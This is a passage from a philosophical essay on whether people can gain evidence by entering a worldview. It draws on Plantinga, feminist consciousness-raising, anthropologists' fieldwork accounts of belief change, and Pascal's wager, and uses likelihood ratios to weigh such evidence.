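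### The taste of honey

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga borrows a comparison from the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards to describe what believers gain. In a passage that Paul quotes, Plantinga points out that someone who has never tasted honey can know a good deal about its sweetness, including that people find it pleasant, but not what it tastes like. To learn that, she would have to taste it or have the same experience in some other way. Edwards thought that God's loveliness was like this. An unbeliever might take someone else's word that God is lovely, but only a convert perceives it. Plantinga also draws on the *sensus divinitatis*, a natural capacity for sensing God, which the Protestant reformer John Calvin defended. Someone who uses this capacity comes to believe in God without inferring it from anything, much as a person who feels drops on her head on a cloudy day simply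 believes that it is raining.

As the comparison with honey suggests, people learn what an experience is like by having it, and an atheist who prayed every day for a year might come to understand believers much better. But nobody doubts that honey exists, whereas God's existence is in dispute. Even a person with no sense of taste can see the jar, and she can test whether other people taste a difference by asking them to tell unlabelled spoonfuls of honey and sugar syrup apart.

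The honey example is also a poor model for believing a whole creed. Fales observes in *Alvin Plantinga, Warranted Christian Belief* that Plantinga sets out to defend many of the details that distinguish Christianity from other theistic traditions. A person could perceive that God is lovely and still have no idea whether Christians or Muslims are right about him.

### What women learned from one another

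The argument for inside evidence doesn't depend on religion. In the late 1960s, groups of American women began meeting to talk about their own lives, a practice they called consciousness-raising. Its main advocate was Kathie Sarachild, a founding member of New York Radical Women. In her account, quoted in On the Issues Magazine's *Women’s Liberation Consciousness-Raising*, the practice began when a member called Anne said something that moved everyone in the group, and they decided "on the spot" that they needed to raise their consciousness some more. In *A Program for Feminist Consciousness-Raising*, Sarachild assumed that women could learn something about their situation from their feelings, so members were to examine a feeling before deciding whether to stifle it.

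A woman might have joined such a group believing that her boss's groping was her own bad luck, or her own fault. Once several others had described the same thing, she would have had good reason to think again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* notes that knowing what sexual harassment is differs from recognising "I have been sexually harassed", and that many women who know that women in general are disadvantaged find it hard to see this in their own lives. A group could help them see it, and its evidence was hard to get elsewhere because few women would have told such stories to a stranger conducting a survey. As with James's gentlemen, the newcomer had to offer trust before anyone would confide in her, but she didn't have to accept a theory first.

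Feminist standpoint theory turns this into a general claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, its supporters hold that knowledge depends on social position, that marginalised people are better placed to notice and ask about certain things, and that research on power should start from their lives. A modest version is hard to deny. Car mechanics usually know better than drivers what is wrong with a car, and a secretary may know things about her boss that his friends don't. The claim that subordinated groups better understand how society as a whole works is more controversial. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argues for it in a way that resembles James's train example. She thinks that when women together refuse to be treated as sexual objects, they discover that this treatment is neither natural nor necessary, and that their campaigns help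 to make this true.

It is less clear whether members learned the larger theory or were recruited to it. Sarachild says in *Consciousness-Raising* that the practice began among women who all considered themselves radicals. Her guide for new groups took them over several months from individual self-exploration to shared conclusions and an analysis of women's oppression, so the intended conclusion was known before anyone had told a story. A critic quoted in Encyc's *Consciousness raising* thought the groups were the movement's most successful way of organising, but complained that the emphasis on personal experience concealed "prior political and philosophical assumptions". The Trad Wives also compared their lives and together concluded that feminism had harmed them. If much the same method can lead women to blame either men's power or feminism, their agreement is weak evidence for either explanation.

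The stories women told in consciousness-raising groups are better evidence than their agreement. If a dozen women describe harassment by their employers, each learns that she isn't the only one. A dozen self-selected radicals can't establish how common harassment is, but a researcher who knows what to ask can survey other women. *A New Era of Consciousness Raising* (Freedman, 2013) quotes a participant who recalls that members went on to build rape crisis centres and domestic violence shelters. Outsiders can count the women who use a shelter, including men who could never have joined a group. Women may have needed the groups to discover what was happening to them, but afterwards they could share much of the evidence with people who had never been to a meeting.

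### Learning to read an X-ray

Some training plainly improves perception. A new medical student who looks at a chest X-ray may see ribs and a grey blur where a radiologist sees a small tumour. At first she has to take her teacher's word for it, because she can't judge his claims properly until he has changed the way she sees. In this respect her training is like entering a worldview. But people who can't read an X-ray can still find out whether the tumour is there. A surgeon can remove the tissue, and a pathologist can look at it under a microscope.

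Suppose that before her training, a radiology student reports a tumour in half of the patients who have one and half of those who don't. Her reports then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they are worthless as evidence. After training, she reports a tumour in 90 per cent of the patients who have one and 10 per cent of those who don't, which gives a ratio of 9. Anyone can compile these figures from the hospital's records and use them to tell whether a student has learned to see tumours or only to talk like a radiologist.

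Outsiders can check only some of a wine taster's claims. If she claims to recognise a grape variety, her friends can cover the label and see whether she gets it right. But when she calls a wine magnificent, they can only ask other tasters, who may have learned what to admire from the same teachers. She may well have learned to appreciate something real, as Cottingham's viewer may have with the painting, but nobody can prove this to a person who doesn't taste it.

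Prayer is harder to check than either. Researchers could count how many people come to sense God after a year of praying, but to work out a likelihood ratio they would also need to know how many would sense him if he did not exist. They can't measure that, because they have no group of people for whom they already know God is absent.

### People who went in and saw nothing

Adherents of a false worldview can also promise evidence to those who enter it. Karbasizadeh (2007), in *Critical Examination of Plantinga's Defense of Christian Exclusivism*, raises this problem for believers who rely on religious experience to conclude that their religion alone is right. He argues that they need independent support for thinking they have a special source of knowledge that their opponents lack, and that without it they can't rationally keep their belief. Plantinga claims that if Christianity is true,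 Christian belief is probably warranted, and he accepts that something similar is probably true of Judaism, Islam and several other religions. This may reassure people who already belong to one of them, but it doesn't help an outsider decide which to enter.

Believers can make the promise even harder to test by explaining away failures. They may tell a visitor who saw nothing that she wasn't sincere. On the theological view Paul describes, something has blocked or corrupted her ability to sense God.

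Suppose that 80 per cent of visitors who spend a month at a monastery would seem to sense God if he exists, and that 40 per cent would seem to sense him through suggestion alone if he doesn't. A visitor with a credence of 0.1 that God exists should move to about 0.18 if she seems to sense him, and to about 0.04 if she doesn't. Now suppose that the monks count only sincere visitors, and treat a failure to sense God as proof of insincerity. Every visitor they count will then have seemed to sense God whether or not he exists, so their perfect record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way.

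Defenders of inside evidence can fairly reply that some people don't try. A student who gives up radiology after a week has no grounds for saying there is nothing to see in an X-ray. But her teachers can say beforehand how long the course takes, and even a bored or doubtful student who completes it will usually learn to read X-rays. If the monks also said beforehand what a proper attempt involved, and kept to that definition, a proper attempt that failed would start to count as evidence against their claims.

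Plantinga also answers that getting to know a person often depends on that person's cooperation. If someone asks a friend why he is smiling, the friend may choose not to explain. God may likewise choose when to make himself known, so nobody should expect to experience him at a set time. This is a good reason to treat a month at the monastery without any experience of God as weak evidence against him, but it doesn't make another visitor's experience stronger evidence for him.

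Plantinga also observes that people check whether they really saw a horse by having further experiences, which could mislead them too. If nobody can check the senses as a whole without relying on them, it seems unfair to demand more of religious experience. This is a serious point, but the senses could have contradicted one another constantly, and they don't. People with very different worldviews also agree about whether there is a horse in the field. They agree much less about God, and what they report sensing often matches what their own tradition taught them to expect.

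### What an outsider can check

An outsider can check a claim based on inside evidence when it has consequences that people can observe without the training or the belief. Claims about tumours, grape varieties and harassment at work all have such consequences, even if insiders had to make the discoveries first. Many claims about what a practice does for people have them too. James held that believers are better off even in this life, and researchers can study whether they are calmer or happier, although a belief can make someone happy without being true.

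She has to rely on people who have had an experience to tell her what it feels like. From outside, she cannot check claims that trained people perceive something that leaves no other trace, such as God's presence or the rightness of a wife's obedience. If such evidence exists, she may have to immerse herself in the worldview to get it. James would have her judge the belief by where it leads, and keep it if "the total drift of thinking continues to confirm it". But by then the practice may have changed how she thinks. If she needs only to act trustingly, like the man among the gentlemen, she could try taking part without accepting the belief.

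## Whether anthropologists can take part without coming to believe

As part of their work, anthropologists pray, hunt and mourn with people whose beliefs they don't share, and many try to set aside the question of whether those beliefs are true. If this works, a person can get most of the benefits of entering a worldview she rejects without risking her own beliefs. Fieldworkers have been trying it for about a century, often for a year or more at a time, and several have written candidly about how it affected them.

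### Bracketing as a professional rule

In *Belief or Experience?*, the anthropologist Fiona Bowie describes her discipline's main method, participant observation. The fieldworker learns a society's language and manners, joins in its rituals and, as far as she can, picks up its bodily habits. What seemed bizarre at first comes to seem normal, and she begins to notice how odd some of her own assumptions are. The method therefore works only if it changes her to some extent. Bracketing is meant to allow this change without affecting her judgement about gods and witches.

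The sociologist Peter Berger, himself a Lutheran, proposed a strict form of bracketing in 1967, which he called "methodological atheism". Bialecki (2014), in *Does God Exist in Methodological Atheism?*, explains that scholars who follow it treat religious ideas and institutions as human creations and set aside the question of whether a god might correspond to these ideas. Suppose a woman at a revival meeting says that God has cured her back pain. A methodological atheist might describe how the congregation taught her to expect a cure and how she gained standing by testifying to one. He can't cite God's action as the cause, even if he privately believes it was.

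Methodological agnosticism, which the religious studies scholar Ninian Smart preferred, is less restrictive because it lets an anthropologist describe the same meeting without assuming that a full explanation would leave God out. The two positions are easy to confuse. The anthropologist Meyer Fortes wrote in 1980 that his colleagues "cannot but be agnostic" if they want to be objective, and Willerslev and Suhr (2018), in *Is there a place for faith in anthropology?*, quote this as a good summary of methodological atheism.

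Both rules restrict what a scholar may offer as an explanation, but neither gives her a way to control what she comes to believe. A juror can leave an inadmissible confession out of her reasons for a verdict and still be unable to forget it. An anthropologist could likewise keep God out of her article even if she came to believe in him during her fieldwork.

Some fieldworkers who talk of bracketing have already made up their minds. Bowie recalls an anthropologist telling a conference about an elder in Papua New Guinea whom missionaries were pressing to convert. The old man asked whether the anthropologist believed in the ancestors. The anthropologist wanted to reassure him but felt obliged to say no. Bowie suspects that the elder was really asking whether the ancestors still had power. She says she could have answered yes to that, although she couldn't honestly claim that they exist independently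 of the people who believe in them. Both anthropologists had reached a conclusion about whether the ancestors exist and normally kept quiet about it, which is easier than suspending judgement.

### Going native

Europeans in the colonies said that a white official or trader had "gone native" if he took up local dress, food, family life or religion. They usually meant it as an insult, because they thought he had sunk to a lower level. Anthropologists, many of whom worked under colonial governments, adopted the phrase to warn fieldworkers against losing their scholarly distance.

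Critics object to the contempt in the phrase and to the idea of a single native outlook for a visitor to adopt. Willerslev once spent months in a Siberian log cabin with a young hunter called Ivan, and they were starving. One night Willerslev dreamed that he drank a woman's milk, then killed and ate her, while a child lay nearby. The next day he shot a moose cow and her calf and drank the milk from the cow's udder. Shaken by the resemblance, he pressed Ivan for an explanation, but Ivan said he didn't know why such things happened and advised him to stop looking for proof. Adopting Ivan's outlook would have meant adopting his uncertainty too.

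Anthropologists also apply the warning unevenly. In a reply to Willerslev and Suhr, Tanya Luhrmann points out that fieldwork has led her colleagues to argue for new ways of living in their own societies, as Margaret Mead did about sex. Very few have said in print that it changed how they think about the supernatural at home.

Fear of going native is older than academic anthropology. Harding's *The Ethnographic Act* draws on the literary scholar Christopher Herbert's account of early nineteenth-century Protestant missionaries in the South Pacific. They lived among islanders for years, learned their languages almost from scratch and recorded their customs in detail, sometimes with admiration. They also went on condemning those customs as depraved. They were sure they were right, and their employers expected them to stay sure. Their example shows that people can live close to a rival worldview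 for years without adopting it, but it doesn't show that bracketing works, because the missionaries never suspended judgement.

### Living by the oracle

Fieldwork can change an anthropologist's habits, experiences or beliefs. She may start thinking of local explanations when something goes wrong, or see and feel things she never did at home, without believing anything new.

While living among the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s, E. E. Evans-Pritchard adopted their way of settling important questions. The Azande gave poison to a chicken and asked the poison to kill or spare the bird according to the answer. Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison and ran his household by its verdicts, and he wrote that this worked as well as any other method he knew. Tossing a coin would also settle many household questions well enough, so his satisfaction is little evidence that the poison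 gave true answers.

He also found himself blaming witchcraft when things went wrong for him, and often had to make an effort to stop. Yet in his 1937 book on the Azande he wrote that witches, as the Azande conceive them, "clearly cannot exist". In an essay from the end of his life, however, he said that he had in a way believed in witchcraft while he lived among people who took it for granted, and that he rejected it in his own culture. If so, his belief depended on his surroundings, like that of the student who accepts evolution to please his flatmates. He later became a Catholic, but as Luhrmann notes, he chose a conventional religion from home.

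### Luhrmann among the magicians

Luhrmann wanted to repeat Evans-Pritchard's study among people who had learned science at school. For *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (Luhrmann, 1989), she joined educated, middle-class Londoners who practised ritual magic and was initiated into several groups. According to International Times' *Persuasions of the Witch’s Craft by Tania Lurhmann*, she spent almost every night of fourteen months with magicians, performing rituals, making robes and reading tarot cards.

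She coined the term "interpretive drift" for a shift in how newcomers interpreted events, so slow that many didn't notice it. They usually began by taking part, often out of curiosity, rather than by deciding that magic was real. She divides the process into changes of interpretation, experience and rationalisation, which overlap in practice.

A computer programmer who joins a coven learns tarot and astrology, which give her many symbols and connections to look for. A chance meeting with an old friend now looks significant because of a card she drew that morning. She also learns what counts as a successful ritual. She might perform one to help her career and count any good news about work in the next three months as a success. If she would get such news nine times in ten with or without the ritual, the news has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the ritual worked. It will still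 feel like confirmation, especially if she has learned to blame her failures on poor concentration.

Meanwhile, she is meditating and practising visualisation. Her mental images become more vivid, and during rituals she feels something the other members call power, a word that used to be jargon to her.

Then a sceptical friend asks the programmer how she can believe in magic. Some magicians told Luhrmann that magic involves real forces which scientists haven't yet discovered. Others said that it is true on a separate plane where ordinary standards don't apply, or that nobody can say what is objectively true. Still others said that magic is a metaphor and its literal truth doesn't matter. The programmer finds these arguments after she has become attached to magic, and if she can't defend one, she can switch to another.

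Drift is not always a mistake, since a student learning to read X-rays goes through something similar. But a pathologist can correct the student, while the programmer has nobody to tell her that her ritual failed.

Luhrmann herself drifted partway toward belief. In the filmed interview *Tanya Luhrmann* (Macfarlane, 2022), she describes reading a magician's book on a train and trying hard to understand it from the inside. She began to feel an electric current running through her, and then her bag started smoking because a bicycle-light battery was melting. Another time, when she had been absorbed in a novel about King Arthur, she woke to see six druids standing by her window. She says she saw them as something out in the world, not as part of a dream. Psychologists call such experiences on waking hypnopompic, and she notes that they aren't especially rare.

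These experiences changed her theory. She had expected to explain magicians' beliefs by their stories and inferences. As she says in Tresch and Luhrmann's *Talking to spirits and other anthropotechnical things*, she found instead that they felt power in their veins and sometimes heard gods speak. She went on to study how people learn to have such experiences, including in an experiment on prayer. Her experiences taught her about magicians but left open whether magic works. In *The anthropology of mind* (Luhrmann and Fortier 2017), she tells a similar story about her supervisor, Stephen Hugh-Jones, who took the hallucinogen ayahuasca in Amazonia and saw London double-decker buses, then spirits. Afterwards he understood much better why people there believe in spirits, but the buses suggest that his mind was supplying at least some of the material.

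Luhrmann never came to believe in magic, and she admits one reason in her 1989 book. She had a strong incentive not to say that rituals affect the material world, because she was there to write an observer's account and agreeing with the magicians would have undermined it. Anthropologists could get involved, but they weren't meant to go native. This is a good explanation of why she didn't convert, but it isn't evidence against magic, since she would have had the same incentive if magic worked. Her friendships with the magicians pushed her towards belief, but they weren't evidence either. She also had better grounds for doubt, such as the ordinary explanation for the druids. She admits that she can't explain the battery, but a cheap battery can overheat without magic.

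### A preacher's language

Luhrmann was trying hard to think like a magician when she felt the electric current, whereas Susan Harding was only trying to conduct an interview. In the 1980s Harding was studying fundamentalist Baptists in Lynchburg, Virginia, the home of the television preacher Jerry Falwell. *Convicted by the Holy Spirit* describes her interview with a local pastor, Reverend Cantrell. When she asked how he had become a pastor, he talked for fifteen minutes about how God had saved him. Within a few minutes of meeting her, he had turned the interview into an attempt to convert her, which lasted an hour and a half. On the drive back to her motel, she pulled out from a stop sign and another car nearly hit her. She braked, sat stunned for a moment and asked herself, "What is God trying to tell me?"

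Harding explains this by treating conversion as a kind of language learning. Cantrell told her that he had gone to church throughout his childhood without hearing the gospel properly, until a preacher "got down on my case" when he was fifteen. The story encouraged Harding to see herself as the boy in the pew, someone who might think she was a Christian and be wrong. Cantrell equated only listening with being lost and speaking with being saved. He then told stories in which listeners became speakers, and finally urged her to speak too.

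On Harding's account, a listener starts to convert when she uses the preacher's phrases in her inner speech. For a while they compete with her old way of describing her life. Conversion is complete when the new language replaces the old one and she speaks it publicly as her own. Harding had got as far as inner speech at the stop sign, where she writes that the thought was in her voice but not in her language.

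She objects to social scientists who explain conversion by troubles such as a divorce or a lost job, because people who don't convert have the same troubles. She thinks such troubles only make people more willing to listen. But she also mentions that, at the start of her fieldwork, she was alone with Cantrell, sitting in a chair usually used by people who wanted spiritual help. Her case shows how quickly an unbeliever can pick up a habit of interpretation. It doesn't support the interpretation itself, because listening to a fluent preacher for ninety minutes would have led her to ask the same question whether or not God was trying to tell her anything.

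Harding had assumed that she could take part and stay neutral, but her hosts thought she must be either saved or lost. When she said that she was only writing a book, several told her that God was using the book to bring her to him. Jeanne Favret-Saada had a similar problem when she studied witchcraft in rural Normandy. As Bowie recounts, nobody would discuss it with a detached researcher, and people began to talk only when they decided that she was an "unwitcher", someone who can lift spells. She accepted the role and trained with an established unwitcher. She had given up neutrality in the field, but she kept her scientific outlook and later described witchcraft as an institution that helped farmers' heirs take control of family property.

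In *The Ethnographic Act*, Harding explains that she kept her distance by having part of herself stay outside each experience and watch. Where a Baptist would have concluded that God was real, she told herself, "Oh, that's what they mean when they say 'God spoke to me'". She regards this as a trained discipline, rather like the Baptists' own. It seems to have worked, since she remained secular. But someone who automatically treats every religious experience as information about religious people, as Harding would have done even if God had been speaking to her, is closed-minded in Fantl's sense.

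### Ewing's charge against the taboo

Katherine Ewing thinks anthropologists give up too much for this kind of safety. Her article *Dreams from a Saint* (Ewing, 1994) grew out of fieldwork among Sufis (Muslim mystics) in Pakistan. Howard retells its central episode in *Beyond Belief*. A Sufi saint promised Ewing that he would come to her while she slept. That night she dreamed that a white horse approached her, and she felt something touch her thumb so distinctly that she woke and sat up. The young woman in the next bed said it was the saint, just as he had promised. Ewing remarked on the power of suggestion, but the feeling of the touch continued to trouble her.

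Later she mentioned the dream to a Pakistani psychiatrist, expecting him to find it as unimportant as she did. He was keenly interested, although he shared her psychological training. She began to explore Sufism herself, met another saint and had another dream. Howard says that Ewing eventually accepted that the saint had come to her, but also that she continued to hesitate between a Freudian explanation and a Sufi one. Her experience changed, and she became more willing to take the Sufi explanation seriously, but it is less clear that she reached a settled belief.

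Ewing argues that the taboo against going native stops anthropologists from learning. If a fieldworker decides in advance that she will never accept what her hosts tell her about saints, she treats them only as people to be explained and ignores the possibility that they know something she doesn't. Ewing calls this refusal a "hegemonic act" because the anthropologist insists that the whole relationship fit Western terms.

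Ewing is right that a rule against reaching a conclusion is a bad way of finding out whether the conclusion is true. But a fieldworker can drop the rule and still conclude that no saint visited her. Her dream isn't strong evidence of a visit, because a person who goes to sleep expecting a saint is more likely to dream of a visitor even if saints can't enter dreams. Other claims would make better tests. Several Pakistanis who had studied abroad told Ewing that their saint had helped them in exams. If a saint could regularly supply answers that a student didn't know, an examiner who had never heard of Sufism could confirm it.

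The political part of the charge doesn't settle the question either. Colonial arrogance may explain why many Western scholars dismissed saints and spirits, and it is a good reason for them to look again, but it isn't evidence that the spirits exist. Howard also sees a practical difficulty, since an anthropologist who adopts her hosts' beliefs may find that they conflict with those of the next people she studies.

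Luhrmann's answer to Ewing's worry is more moderate. She told Fortier that nobody needs first-hand experience to understand other people, but that it gives an insight they can't get any other way. Her own work supports this, because she had the experience and learned a good deal from it without adopting the magicians' conclusion.

Some fieldworkers couldn't break the taboo if they tried. Jacob Copeman and John Hagström, also replying to Willerslev and Suhr, collect reports from anthropologists who took part and felt nothing. Ruy Blanes attended Pentecostal churches in Lisbon and Madrid without hiding his atheism. People told him that God had to touch him and that he would feel it in his body, but he never did. Galina Oustinova-Stjepanovic underwent an exorcism in Macedonia after a Sufi dervish decided that a jinn, or spirit, had possessed her, and mostly felt uncomfortable at being manhandled.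 She rejects the rule of methodological atheism and suggests that what limits many researchers is "dispositional atheism", a matter of what they are able to feel. These anthropologists didn't need to bracket anything. Their reports don't show whether they lacked a gift, as a believer might say, or weren't suggestible, as a sceptic might.

### When belief did change

Edith Turner did come to believe. In the early 1950s she and her husband, the anthropologist Victor Turner, watched Ndembu healers in Zambia treat an illness called *ihamba*. The Ndembu said that a dead hunter's tooth, which was also a spirit, had entered the patient and was biting her from inside. A healer used a cupping horn to draw it out. Victor Turner interpreted the ritual as skilful social psychology with some hocus-pocus. In 1985, two years after his death, Edith Turner went back and took part. At the climax, she reported,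 she saw a grey sphere about six inches across emerge from the patient's back and then vanish. She was delighted, and from then on she argued that spirits are real and that going native is the proper response to such an experience.

As a Catholic, Turner may have found a world with spirits in it less strange than many of her colleagues would. There is no reason to doubt that she saw something, but other anthropologists have watched similar healings and seen nothing of the kind. Willerslev and his colleague Lotte Meinert watched two healers in Uganda take shells out of a patient's back. They tried to take the ritual seriously, but it looked to them like trickery. At a ceremony in Belém, Brazil, Emma Cohen held the bowl while a healer sucked at a woman's neck and spat out blood and thirteen catfish bones, leaving no mark on her skin. Howard complains that Cohen then wrote about why people believe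 in spirits and hardly discussed the bones. The complaint is fair, because whether the bones were in the healer's mouth beforehand should matter to believers and sceptics alike. Turner's sphere left nothing to examine, but the sighting would be better evidence if several people in the room had described it separately before talking to one another.

Paul Stoller, who trained as a sorcerer among the Songhay of Niger, came to believe that he had powers and that other sorcerers could hurt him. According to Bowie, he finally fled the country because he thought a sorcerer he had offended years earlier was going to attack him. Fleeing is good evidence of belief, since someone only playing a part has no reason to run. Benetta Jules-Rosette joined the African church she was studying, the Apostles of John Maranke. She described her conversion as a sudden shock, so not everyone who comes to believe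 does so gradually.

Christian Suhr is harder to classify. He studied Muslims in Denmark who sought treatment for possession by jinn, and at one exorcism he helped to hold down a man called Feisal. While he thought up secular explanations for Feisal's behaviour, he recited verses from the Qur'an to protect himself. On other occasions he urged patients to see a psychiatrist. A person can have habits and fears that fit a belief he would not be willing to assert.

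Daniel Everett's beliefs changed in the other direction. An American missionary and linguist, he went to the Brazilian Amazon in 1977 to learn the language of a small people called the Pirahã and translate the Bible into it. The Pirahã asked whether he had met Jesus, or knew anyone who had. When he said no, they lost interest, because they gave little weight to stories that no living witness could vouch for. They also seemed happy and felt no need to be saved. By the mid-1980s he had stopped believing in God. He hid this for years, and when he told his family, his marriage broke up. He tells the story in *Don't Sleep, There Are Snakes* (2008).

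Everett's case shows that living among people can undermine a belief they never set out to attack. It doesn't count against bracketing, because he had gone to persuade the Pirahã and wasn't bracketing anything. Much of the change looks like learning. The Pirahã's contentment was evidence against his assumption that people without Christ feel lost, and their question showed how much his message depended on second-hand reports. His marriage and his missionary work gave him strong reasons to keep his faith, so he can't have lost it for the sake of an easier life. But nobody could consistently apply the Pirahã's demand for living witnesses, because it would also rule out most of ancient history.

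Everett also did not go native in any ordinary sense. His book opens with the villagers shouting one morning at a spirit called Xigagaí, whom they could see on a beach across the river. Everett looked where they were pointing and saw only sand. He had adopted part of their standard of evidence, and by that standard he had no reason to believe in Xigagaí.

### Reports that never reach print

Like Ebner's and Shukman's accounts, these stories show what can happen but not how often. Anthropologists who study religion have reasons to keep quiet about their own beliefs. Bowie sent questions about this to some twenty of them. One said she had never discussed such matters in print for fear of being misunderstood, and another had left her own experience of shamanism out of her master's dissertation. Simon Coleman, who studied conservative evangelicals in Sweden, found that people took him for a sympathiser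 merely because he didn't condemn them. Harding published the story of the stop sign, but for years she said little about other episodes because she was afraid of losing her readers. These included a long vision of the end of the world and spells of spiritual hunger that lasted for weeks.

Authors also have a reason to tell a good story, since few readers want a chapter about a ritual that bored the author. Some authors may be joking. John Messenger told his American students every week what an Irish leprechaun named Brendan had been doing in his house, and Bowie can't rule out that he was teasing his readers. A fieldworker who converts and leaves the profession may never write a book.

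Memoirs can't show how often fieldworkers come to believe, because we don't know what share of believers or unbelievers publish. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 fieldworkers come to believe and a fifth of them say so in print, while 38 of the others publish accounts of staying unconvinced. Readers would find ten believers and 38 unbelievers. They would find the same numbers if 200 came to believe and only one in twenty said so in print, with 38 of the others still publishing.

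The memoirs show that some people can take part in a worldview's practices for months, and even have the experiences its holders prize, without coming to accept it. They are weaker evidence that bracketing protected these people. Luhrmann and Harding each had a profession that expected them to come home unconverted, colleagues who would have been dismayed if they had converted, and a book to write in secular language. Someone who explores a rival worldview on her own may use the same mental discipline without any of these supports, and if her new friends become her main company, all the social pressure will come from them.

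## Pascal's advice to act as if one believed, and experiments on playing a part

Luhrmann and Harding joined in other people's rituals and hoped to keep their own beliefs. In contrast, the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal told people who wanted to believe in God, but couldn't, to start behaving as believers do, because he expected belief to follow. If he was right, it may be hard to keep taking part in a worldview's practices without coming to accept it. Psychologists and economists have tested a related claim by getting people to argue for positions they hadn't chosen.

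### The wager and the advice that follows it

In the *Pensées*, notes published in 1670, after his death, Pascal argued that reason can't settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to bet by living either as if God exists or as if he doesn't. Someone who bets on God gains an eternity of happiness if she is right and gives up some worldly pleasures if she is wrong. Even if she thinks the probability that God exists is only 0.01, the infinite reward gives her bet an infinite expected value, which no finite pleasure can match. Pascal concluded that she should bet on God. His argument gives her a reason to want to believe, but no evidence that God exists.

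Pascal then imagines an unbeliever who accepts all this and complains that he is made so that he can't believe. Pascal answers that the man's passions must be the obstacle, since reason now tells him to believe and he still doesn't. By passions, Pascal seems to mean the feelings and habits that attach people to worldly things. Pascal thinks more proofs of God's existence won't weaken these, so he advises the unbeliever to copy people who were once in his position and now believe. They began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said.

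Pascal adds that this will make the man believe quite naturally, "et vous abêtira". The verb comes from *bête*, which means "animal" as a noun and "stupid" as an adjective. A blunt translation would be "and will make you stupid", but many translators soften it. Davis's *Pascal on Self-Caused Belief* quotes a version with "deaden your acuteness", and Warman and Efird's *After Pascal's Wager* uses one with "make you more docile". Elsewhere in the *Pensées*, Pascal writes that people are automata as well as minds, and that habit trains the automaton, which then carries the mind along. On that reading, he is telling the unbeliever to train the part of himself that he shares with animals.

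The choice of translation affects how dangerous the advice is. If going to Mass only calms appetites that were distorting the man's judgement, he may reason better afterwards, but if it makes him worse at spotting bad arguments, he will be less able to notice if his new belief is false.

### Davis's conditions and Mackie's charge

Davis wrote his paper with a former student in mind. Peter, as he calls him, was a minister's son who envied his parents' faith and asked how a person could make himself believe. Davis never managed to talk him out of his doubts. He thinks Pascal's method can work for people like Peter, although it might take months or years. On his reading of Pascal, a person can bring herself to believe a claim if four conditions hold:

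1. Reason can't discover whether the claim is true.
2. She strongly wants to believe it.
3. She understands that believing it is in her interest.
4. She acts as if she believes it.

Davis counts experience as part of reason. If a millionaire offered her a fortune to believe that a twenty-foot rhinoceros is hiding in the college gymnasium, her failure to believe it therefore wouldn't refute Pascal, because she can find out that there is no such animal. Davis also interprets the fourth condition broadly. Besides going to Mass, she could spend time with believers, commit herself publicly, read the great theologians and never question the religion's central claims.

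Someone who immerses herself in a worldview she rejects may do most of these things. But she doesn't want to believe it and may see no benefit in believing it, so Davis's account doesn't predict that she will. The account doesn't rule it out either, because he says the four conditions are enough to produce belief but leaves open whether people can come to believe without all of them.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie accepted that Pascal's method could work but thought it was self-deception. In a passage Davis quotes, he calls it "playing tricks on oneself" and says that a person who deliberately cultivates belief this way suppresses her critical faculties. He thought this was plainly irrational when the odds against God's existence were long.

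Davis replies that Pascal's advice applies only where reason can't decide, so following it never means believing something the evidence counts against. He adds a fifth condition, that the choice must be forced in James's sense, which rules out suspending judgement. Since nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, he concludes that someone in this position is within her rights to try to make herself believe.

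This shows at most that she can't avoid choosing how to live. She could go to Mass every Sunday for years with a credence of 0.5 that God exists. Jackson (2023), in *Faithfully Taking Pascal's Wager*, distinguishes betting on God by believing in him from betting on him by acting as if he exists, and suggests that a person can have real faith without belief. If Jackson is right, the unbeliever can take the wager without changing her beliefs.

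Davis's suggestions also make Mackie's charge more plausible. Davis says in a footnote that a person who follows Pascal's advice can keep an open mind about later evidence. She can hardly do so if she has also resolved never to question the religion's central claims.

Davis dislikes the idea of recommending pretence. He would rather the sceptic told anyone who asked that she didn't believe, and that she was behaving as Christians do in the hope of learning to believe. This would keep her from deceiving other people. But if she did come to believe, she might still worry that it was only because of "a process of self-hypnosis". Davis thinks Pascal expected religious experiences to come later and give her better grounds for belief. By then, however, she would have spent months hoping for such experiences and learning to recognise them.

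### Whether the new belief could be rational

In his lecture *What Happens after Pascal's Wager*, Daniel Garber (2009) asks whether a belief acquired by acting as if one believed could ever be rational. One difficulty is that the convert changes her mind because she went to Mass and took holy water, without learning anything that bears on whether God exists. Warman and Efird compare this objection to the case of a pill that makes people believe something whatever their evidence.

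They answer it with the story of Sally, an agnostic who finds the evidence inconclusive and joins a church for Pascal's reasons. She gradually picks up the congregation's standards for how much evidence is enough. By those standards, the evidence she already had is enough, so she believes. To show that this can be reasonable, they describe two colleagues in a café, Ainsley and Hector. Ainsley wrongly thinks that Hector has a peanut allergy, so he won't believe that the cookies are free of peanuts without very good evidence. When Hector tells him he isn't allergic, Ainsley needs less evidence and believes it on what he already had. Sally also comes to need less evidence, because being wrong about God would once have embarrassed her and might have distanced her from her friends, but nobody at church will think less of her for believing.

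The story shows how Sally could come to believe without breaking the rules she holds at the time. But Ainsley relaxed his standards because he had learned that a mistake would be harmless, while Sally relaxed hers because she was around different people. If her credence in God was 0.6 when she joined the congregation, a lower standard might lead her to count that as belief, but it would give her no reason to move to 0.95. If she does move that far without new evidence, the congregation has changed her credence as well as her standards.

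The other difficulty Garber raises is that the same method would work for rival religions. Someone who studied the Talmud, kept kosher and went to synagogue would become a believing Jew. If she prayed in a mosque and visited Mecca, she would become a Muslim, and if she joined a coven, she would come to believe in magic. Garber sees every reason to think that these beliefs would be as rational as a Catholic's.

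This differs from the better-known "many gods" objection to the wager itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people could make a similar wager for Islam, some kinds of Buddhism or competing Christian sects, so Pascal's argument doesn't show which to bet on. Jackson favours the common reply that a person should bet on the most probable religion that promises an infinite reward. That might help someone choose a religion, but it wouldn't justify the extra confidence they gained by practising it, since they would have gained much the same confidence in another by practising that instead.

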